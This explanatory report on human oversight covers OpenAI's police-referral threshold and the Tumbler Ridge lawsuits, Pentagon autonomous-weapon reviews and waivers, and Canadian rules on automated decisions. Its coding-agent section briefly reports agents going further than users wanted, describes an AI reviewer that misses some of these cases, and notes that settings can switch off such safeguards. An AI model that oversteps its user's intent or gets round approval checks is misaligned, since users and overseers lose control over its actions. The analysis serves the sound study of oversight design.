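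OpenAI already scans conversations, so a narrow duty to report whatever its own reviewers find credible would not add any monitoring. But it would give every company a reason to find fewer credible cases. A firm could avoid reporting by scanning fewer chats or telling reviewers not to use the word "credible". Preventing this would also require a duty to monitor conversations, which is what Geist objects to. This seems to me the hardest problem for supporters of mandatory referral.

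Another worry is false reports. A company that is penalised for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, will refer almost anything, which moves it towards the bottom row of the table. Al-Sibai also raises the danger of *swatting*, in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. Even a sincere report can go badly if officers without de-escalation training arrive during a mental-health crisis.

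The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts a chilling effect on conversations about crime, extremism and mental health. The people deterred may include those who have frightening thoughts but no intention of acting on them, and who would benefit from asking for help. Deterrence would also weaken detection. If the looser threshold led a tenth of the dangerous users in the example to keep their plans out of ChatGPT, it would catch about 29 plans instead of 32, and its gain over the strict threshold would shrink from 12 to about nine.

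On balance, the case for opening OpenAI's threshold to outside inspection is stronger than the case for a broad duty to refer. Bruno (2026) comes close to this view in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* He argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy, but that the public can't tell whether a threshold works if nobody outside the company may examine it.

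### The lawsuits

Altman apologised to the town in April. The first families sued within days, on the morning after OpenAI published its safety statement, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. Thirty more suits followed on 2 September, and British Columbia and the local school district sued on 21 September. By November there were 41 suits, with claims including negligence, a defective product and failure to warn.

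On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss all the cases. It argues that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. According to Infobae, it also points out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That is relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen this attack, but it is less helpful as a defence of the referral decision, because under OpenAI's new criteria a user need not name a target. The company has separately asked for the cases to be heard in British Columbia, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to consider that request on 17 December.

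On 3 December Corley ordered the chat logs made public with narrow redactions, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed. Outsiders will be able to judge from the logs whether the June messages met the threshold, but they would need internal emails and testimony to learn who recommended what inside the company.

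British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce documents about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar, and the company has gone to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Canada's bill and the missing numbers

Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for Canada's new online safety bill, called OpenAI's decision an "egregious human error". The bill, C-34, nevertheless leaves that decision with the company, because its first-reading text contains no express duty to tell the police. It would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. It would also let the government regulate how operators handle such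 situations, and that power might be broad enough to require them to tell the police.

A company would have to disclose its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times it notified them. The regulator would also receive the circumstances of each notification, but the public version of the report would leave them out to protect investigations.

The bill would probably cover ChatGPT. According to Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the least certain part of the definition is whether a system is capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, and the bill doesn't require the system to have been designed for that. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting* reports that officials said in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up.

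There is currently no public count of OpenAI's referrals to the police. In the letter, O'Leary promised that the company would work on transparency about its reporting to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* figures for January to June 2026 include 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. They don't include threats of violence that OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative. The company's report for the second half of 2025 also omits these referrals, since it counts only requests that OpenAI received.

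Even the count that C-34 requires covers only the cases a company refers. It would omit the decisions that matter most here, those in which staff consider a referral and decide against it, as in June 2025. A more useful report would also give the number of cases that reached the investigation tier, the number that reviewers wanted to refer, and how often someone more senior overruled them.

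## United States autonomous weapons: a senior review that can be waived

Senior officials have to approve certain American autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military can field them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official, can waive both approvals. The Pentagon now has to report each waiver to Congress, whereas OpenAI did not have to tell anyone outside the company that it had decided against calling the police.

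The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) first issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, contrary to some news reports.

### Which weapons need the review

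The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some are *operator-supervised*, meaning a person can stop an attack. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Telling a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not count as selecting a target.

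Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they fall under an exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode.

| Exempt use | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Defending bases, vehicles or ships with people in them | Operator-supervised, against objects only, to intercept attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers |
| Defending drones and other uncrewed vehicles | Operator-supervised, against objects only |
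| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Against objects only |

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles at all.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, may be broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the news site Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. A robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fire on enemy tanks it encountered. The exemption covers only attacks on objects, but tanks usually have people inside.

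The 2023 version also extended the base-defence exemption to networks in which the weapon and its supervisor are in different places. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing the weapon to keep firing if the connection fails. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

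### Two approvals by three officials

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of staff from across the department supports these officials.

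At the development stage, the officials check the design and the plans for testing. The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Before fielding, the officials look for trained operators, a completed legal review, a system for monitoring the weapon in use, and evidence from realistic tests. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

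At both stages, they must verify that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

A fixed rule determines which weapons need review, but the military service that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it. If a service is unsure whether a weapon needs review, it can ask the working group for advice. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what the officials approved. Whether that has happened is difficult to judge when engineers update the software often.

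Laboratory work and field experiments do not need senior review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said so at the time, when the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still experiments. But moving a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, which does need senior review.

### Approving a weapon and approving an attack

The senior officials approve a type of weapon and have no part in the attacks it later carries out. Once it is in service, a commander decides when and where to activate it, and the software may then select individual targets. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, a radiologist looked at every image.

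Suppose a new munition would attack the wrong target 3% of the time, and the senior reviewers require a redesign that lowers this to 1%. Over 2,000 attacks, the review would prevent 40 mistakes, and 20 would still happen. If a person also had to approve each attack and caught 60% of the remaining mistakes, that would prevent another 12. But a person with two seconds to decide during a missile salvo might catch almost none of them. In that case, reviewing the weapon beforehand is a better use of human judgement, because the reviewers have months to test it.

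The directive doesn't require a human operator to be in the loop. It sets out how the Pentagon can approve a weapon that needs no operator after activation, a type the Congressional Research Service describes as "human out of the loop". In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, a news site, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe how the military operates now.

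The review also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. If the software finds and ranks possible targets but an operator selects them, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school during the war with Iran after labelling it a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Such data can also mislead an operator choosing targets for an exempt weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

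### How the waiver works

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. All three reviewers at each stage must approve, so an under secretary who expected a colleague to object could request a waiver instead.

The directive does not define "urgent military need", limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review after the emergency has passed. The waiver covers only the senior review. The services must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it, but senior officials no longer have to verify that this work was good enough.

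### Why nobody outside could tell an exemption from a waiver

In 2019, when the directive was about seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it had not yet required a senior review for any weapon. Breaking Defense noted that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the department had waived the review for any that did.

An exemption means the rule never applied to the weapon, while a waiver means the Deputy Secretary set aside a rule that did apply. In both cases the weapon reaches the troops without senior approval, and an outsider sees no review. A weapon still in the experimental stage would also have had no review.

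The Pentagon has since disclosed less. When campaigners asked in January 2023 how it had used the process, it said it couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) a similar answer that September. The number of waivers would reveal very little to an enemy, so keeping it secret is harder to defend than keeping a weapon's capabilities secret.

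The two should be easier to tell apart inside the department, because the 2023 directive calls for acquisition rules that require staff to document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon is exempt. An inspector with access to those files could check whether the reasons were sound.

### What Congress now learns

Congress has added three reporting duties through its annual defence acts.

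| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Each waiver of the directive | Within 30 days |

A waiver notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by issuing a new one. Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

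Members of the defence committees can now work out more than the public could in 2019. If a weapon is in service and they have received neither a record of its approval nor a waiver notice, the department must have either treated it as exempt or broken the law. The public may still not know, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish the notice. The notice must be unclassified, but the details can go into a classified annex.

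The department must now explain an urgent need to Congress when it waives the review, but the fiscal 2026 act requires no notice when the department decides that a weapon is exempt. An exemption needs only internal paperwork, so officials have a new reason to call a borderline case exempt. If the number of waivers stays at zero, Congress should ask to see the exemption files before treating that number as reassuring.

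### Recording a waiver and forbidding one

Under the notification law, the Deputy Secretary can still waive the review without the committees' approval, and a weapon could be in combat for weeks before they learn of the waiver. They can then hold hearings, cut off funding or change the law, and the Deputy Secretary knows this before signing. That pressure is useful, but it depends on committee members reading the notices and being willing to object.

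A prohibition would make the use unlawful even in urgent cases. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) announced a bill to ban the department from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The bill would regulate each attack, which the directive does not do. Bans can also have exceptions, as civilian laws on human review in Canada and Europe do. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* reports that, according to some arms-control experts, workarounds in Slotkin's bill and a similar one could weaken them.

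### Is speed a good reason to skip the review?

The Pentagon's revised doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, makes a common argument for autonomous weapons, that people will be too slow for future wars. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes the doctrine's forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says a human initiates these actions at present. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not provide them.

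That is a reason to let a weapon fire without waiting for a person, but not to waive the senior review, which happens long before any battle. The exemptions already cover the most obvious emergency, a salvo of missiles aimed at a base or ship.

The better argument for a waiver is that review delays getting a new weapon to the troops. Suppose that enemy rockets kill two soldiers a week, that a new autonomous drone could destroy the launchers, and that review would take 90 days. About 26 soldiers would die during the review. If there is a 10% chance that the review would find a flaw that would otherwise kill 100 people, the review would save ten lives on average, so the Deputy Secretary should waive it. If the chance is 30%, it would save 30 on average, so the review should go ahead. In the routing rule, the cost of review, k, includes the deaths that happen while people wait.

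The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate before anyone has done the review. The Pentagon also sees the deaths caused by delay, which are those of its own soldiers, whereas a faulty weapon may kill civilians in another country. Officials under pressure will probably give the soldiers' deaths more weight.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed for faster approvals in a related area, defences against drones. In a memo he signed in September 2026, he told commanders to treat delay as a risk in itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. When tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues. A similar fast track for the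 senior review would remove much of the need for waivers, and someone would still look at the weapon.

Critics doubt that the safeguards are strong enough even when they are not waived. The directive does not define human judgement, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In a war, officials could sincerely describe almost any promising weapon as urgent.

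Some evidence also suggests that oversight is limited. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff the department's AI principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Not all of these projects were autonomous weapons, so the report can't show how well the senior review works. But senior reviewers are supposed to confirm that monitoring is in place before a weapon is fielded, and a weapon with a waiver would miss that check.

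The number of weapons that need review is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't specify whether to change the senior review or the waiver. It calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so a revision that followed it could shorten the review or leave it unchanged.

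The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. As far as the public can tell, the 2023 review and its waiver still apply. If the department has changed the directive without publishing it, the fiscal 2024 act requires it to tell the defence committees.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions to use force. In July a bipartisan pair of House members proposed doing so, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

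The Senate Armed Services Committee had gone further in June with its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which would write the existing review into law and create a record of failures and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the two chambers had still not agreed on a final act in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Until Congress makes the review a legal requirement, the Pentagon can abolish it by rewriting the directive, and would then no longer need waivers or the notices that go with them.

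## AI agents that ask for approval: prompts users can switch off

A programmer using an AI coding agent can switch off human approval with a keystroke, without claiming an urgent need or telling anyone. The person skipping the review is also the reviewer, and the files at risk are often their own. This makes skipping easier to justify than in a benefits office, but that reason doesn't apply when the files belong to an employer or the data belongs to the employer's customers.

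### Run, ask or refuse

In an agent, a language model proposes actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and ordinary software either carries them out automatically, asks a person first, or refuses. An AI office assistant might check a calendar automatically, ask before paying a supplier, and refuse to change its own permissions.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users and employers write rules that block an action, require approval for it, or allow it. The program checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's documentation. So if an employer blocks every command that touches its cloud servers, a programmer can't add an exception for a harmless one.

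When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the riskier actions. In bypass mode, almost every action runs immediately.

| Setting | What a user can do | What an employer can lock |
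|---|---|---|
| Saved permissions | Choose "don't ask again" for a type of command, which then applies to later sessions on that project | Ignore every rule except the employer's own |
| Auto mode | Switch it on or off during a session | Turn it off for everyone |
| Bypass mode | Start a session with it, after accepting a warning once | Forbid it |
| Refused and always-ask actions | Add more of them | Add ones that users can't remove |
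| Tools that connect to outside services | Nothing, once the employer has set a tool to ask | Require approval of every use, even in bypass mode |

If an employer sets none of these locks, the user makes the choices. The rules also have gaps because they match the text of a command, and the agent can often write the same command another way. Anthropic therefore recommends adding a *sandbox*, an operating-system barrier that limits which files and networks a command can access.

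Even in bypass mode, Claude Code stops before running a command that it recognises as deleting a home folder or another critical location. In a terminal, it asks for approval and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. AWS recommends this kind of safe default when a reviewer is absent. Users can turn off this prompt too, by setting a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

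### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as one that permits any Python script. AWS advises against such blanket permissions, and a script can delete files or send data.

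Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

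The study also covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### Have users stopped paying attention?

An approval rate of 97% could mean either that users are inattentive or that most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

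*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of inattention. It surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, the share was 21%. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In Anthropic's own test, paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

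Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

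Anthropic prefers a more favourable reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this reading, as does the survey, in which 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

The company acknowledges other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and new users approved each step partly because that was the default at the time. The two trends are also averages over all users with a given amount of experience, so the users who interrupt more may not be the ones who switched off the prompts.

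The reasons for interrupting are a bigger problem for this reading. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users are clearly supervising the work, but that is weak evidence that they would stop a dangerous command.

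A user who watches an agent instead of approving each action also needs time to stop harmful actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions, and a user who rushes through the approval prompts stops two. Another user has switched off the prompts, watches half the time and recognises 80% of the harmful actions he sees. He notices four, but if half of those take effect instantly, he also stops only two. He does better than the first user only if he can undo some of the damage, which is often possible with code edits but rarely with sent emails.

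The two readings are compatible. The two groups add up to 121% of the surveyed developers, so at least 21% both watched the agent and often approved actions without close review. The evidence suggests that many users follow the general direction of the work but pay little attention to whether a particular command is safe.

An employer may not notice the difference, because only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that nominal review leaves an agent with more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends timing approvals, tracking how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews.

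Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The usage data support this for routine commands, but the argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, which made up only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February study. An agent that asked for approval only for those would interrupt its user once in every 125 actions, provided the software could reliably identify them.

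### Putting an AI reviewer before the person

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults a developer based on the developer's past responses. This could remove many pointless prompts, but a developer who approves by reflex might teach the agent to stop asking.

Auto mode instead hands most of the reviewing to another model. Developers originally had to turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 the company began making it the default, so users who want to approve actions themselves now have to select that option.

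The AI reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second reasons through the case before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead them to allow something they shouldn't.

In tests described by Anthropic, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of real cases missed to 17%. At those rates, if an agent proposed 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous, the second stage would avoid about 800 needless blocks and let through about five more dangerous actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had detected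 the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

When the AI reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route without waiting for a person. The user gets a notification and can approve the action later. The ordinary prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a single very dangerous proposal does not trigger human review, and neither does an action that the AI reviewer wrongly allows.

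Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result still suggests that an AI reviewer can do better than the average user at reviewing actions. But Anthropic warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

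*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes adding more AI tiers before human review. Cheap models would sort messages and documents, mid-priced ones would look for discrepancies, and the best models would judge the doubtful cases. Clinicians would see only those that were high-risk or still unresolved. The paper's main argument is that clinicians would get too many false alarms if they were sent everything a mid-priced model flagged.

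### Tiered Agentic Oversight

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a hierarchy, called TAO. It imitates how a hospital passes a case from nurse to physician to specialist, but language models fill all the roles. One model lists the expertise that a case needs, and another assigns each role to a tier. Up to three agents in tier 1 make an initial assessment, up to two in tier 2 do a specialist review, and one in tier 3 handles the most complex cases.

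Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence in that level, its reasons, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. One agent's recommendation to escalate is enough to propose moving the case up a tier. However, the next tier can reject the case and return it with feedback, and the case can't move up if the system assigned no agents to that tier at the start. A final agent weighs all the opinions and writes the decision. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

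TAO did better than the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to expose unsafe medical answers, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On medical triage (deciding whom to treat first), it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. An answer on that test is correct if it matches a stated ethical principle, such as fairness, so the score does not measure whether patients would recover.

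Removing the tier 1 agents reduced safety the most, and removing the tier 3 agent reduced it the least. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. Organisations usually keep their best reviewers for the top tier, where they can't correct a mistake that nobody escalates.

In the clinician study, six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios. They first made their own decision, then saw a flowchart of the agents' assessments and the final recommendation. They rated how necessary human oversight was, how confident they were that the system had dealt with the safety risks, and how appropriate its recommendation was. Adding doctors' feedback raised TAO's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. On 20 scenarios, that would be four more correct answers, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

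The doctors agreed with each other only on whether a person was needed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none, their averaged ratings scored 0.61 on that question, 0.26 for the recommendation and −0.10 for safety. Averaged ratings are more reliable than a single doctor's, so a score of 0.61 for six doctors corresponds to about 0.2 for one. A hospital would probably send an escalated case to only one doctor.

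Kim and colleagues also found that the agents were more confident, on average, when TAO asked for a human. In most assessments with confidence above 0.9, the agents rated the case as high or critical risk. The researchers see this as a sign of sophisticated judgement, but a simpler explanation is that the agents had instructions to escalate high-risk cases as well as uncertain ones, and an agent can be very sure that a patient is in danger.

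The finding is a good reason to use risk as a separate trigger for escalation, since many of these cases would not have reached a doctor if the system had escalated only low-confidence ones.

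## Canadian and European law: when a person must take part

Programmers can choose to switch off an agent's approval prompts. Canada and the European Union limit that choice for whoever runs the software.

In Canada, a federal department scores each of its software systems before launch, and a high score means that a person must make every final decision. The EU has no such scale, but its data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and its AI Act will require people to be able to oversee high-risk systems. EU rules for online platforms require staff to take part in deciding users' complaints.

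### Canada: one score for the whole system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Such decisions affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and include rulings on benefit claims or visa applications. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

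| Level | Expected impact | Share of the maximum score | Human part in each decision | Peer review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None required | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | None required | At least one expert |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts |

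At Levels III and IV, the department must also build in specific points where people take part before the final decision. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The peer reviewers examine the system and its paperwork, not applicants' files.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and system testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study from November, a human must still make the final decision at the top two levels. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada.

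If a rule requires only that a person make the final decision, a signature can satisfy it, as with Cigna's sign-off. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, seems to address this weakness. It proposed that people at Levels III and IV check the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it, and that departments record each override and use the records to find faults. Those records would help an inspector spot nominal review, though the draft set no minimum time for a review.

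Setting one level for a whole system takes little effort, but unlike the routing rule, it ignores differences between cases. A Level II benefits system might handle a million small claims and a few hundred in which someone would lose their home if the claim were refused. The department could send those few hundred to a caseworker, but the directive's levels don't require it to.

### How a risky system can score below the line

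The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, questions about impact up to 52, and the type of decision up to eight. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and decision type would get 60 points from them, or 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. High stakes for the applicant therefore can't trigger the human step on their own, since the system would need about 25 more points from other questions before a person had to make the decision. A real system with such serious effects would probably reach that total easily, because it would use a lot of personal data.

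A further 41 questions award points for safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and an appeals process. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available, the tool cuts the risk score by 15%. For example, a system with 95 risk points (56% of the maximum) is at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 81 points (48%), which is Level II. The deduction could let any system with between about 86 and 99 risk points avoid the human decision.

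A good appeals process counts towards removing the review before a decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but appeals are a poor replacement for that earlier review, as the Michigan fraud cases showed.

The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, and the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme is responsible for it. The Treasury Board's staff advise departments and have revised the scoring several times. Kaye reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) that they call the process a work in progress.

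Teams are told to choose the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. This is hard to defend, because a team that has tested its data and found a problem may score higher than a team that never looked. Giving unknown answers the highest score would instead give teams a reason to find out.

Peer reviewers check the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks them to confirm the impact level first and, if they find discrepancies, to pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, though the guide recommends experts from outside the department and requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest. The department can also reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

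Peer review is missing where a department has underrated a system most. If the true level is III, at least one expert will see the department's answers when they produce Level II, but no peer review takes place when they produce Level I. The published assessment is then the only protection, and it works only if a journalist, a lawyer or a rival official reads it and knows enough about the system to spot the wrong answer.

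### What scores low in practice

Some Level I systems affect people's livelihoods more directly than the label suggests. The Government of Canada gave that level to a pilot that uses AI to evaluate job candidates, with a risk score of 33 reduced to 28. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* also rates a machine-learning tool that sorts and prioritises claims at Level I, with a score of 30. Another Government of Canada assessment rates an AI assistant for federal pay at Level II. None of the three systems is required to have a person take part in each decision.

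The hiring pilot was not meant to change the roles of the human resources staff, who presumably still choose whom to hire. But at Level I their involvement is optional, and a manager could later remove it without breaking the directive's rule on human involvement. Changing what the system does would require a new assessment, which might raise the level.

Canadian immigration officials use software to sort applications for temporary visas by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the impact assessment and peer review for that system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants could not tell from them how officials had reached a decision, and pieced together theories from one another's experiences. People who post about their visas on Reddit may be unusually frustrated,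 so the study can't show how many applicants are confused. It does show that publishing an assessment of a system is not the same as telling applicants who reviewed their cases.

### Systems outside the directive

A department can also avoid the questionnaire if the directive does not cover it or its system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It excludes the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems, and any system from before April 2020 that a department has not significantly modified since.

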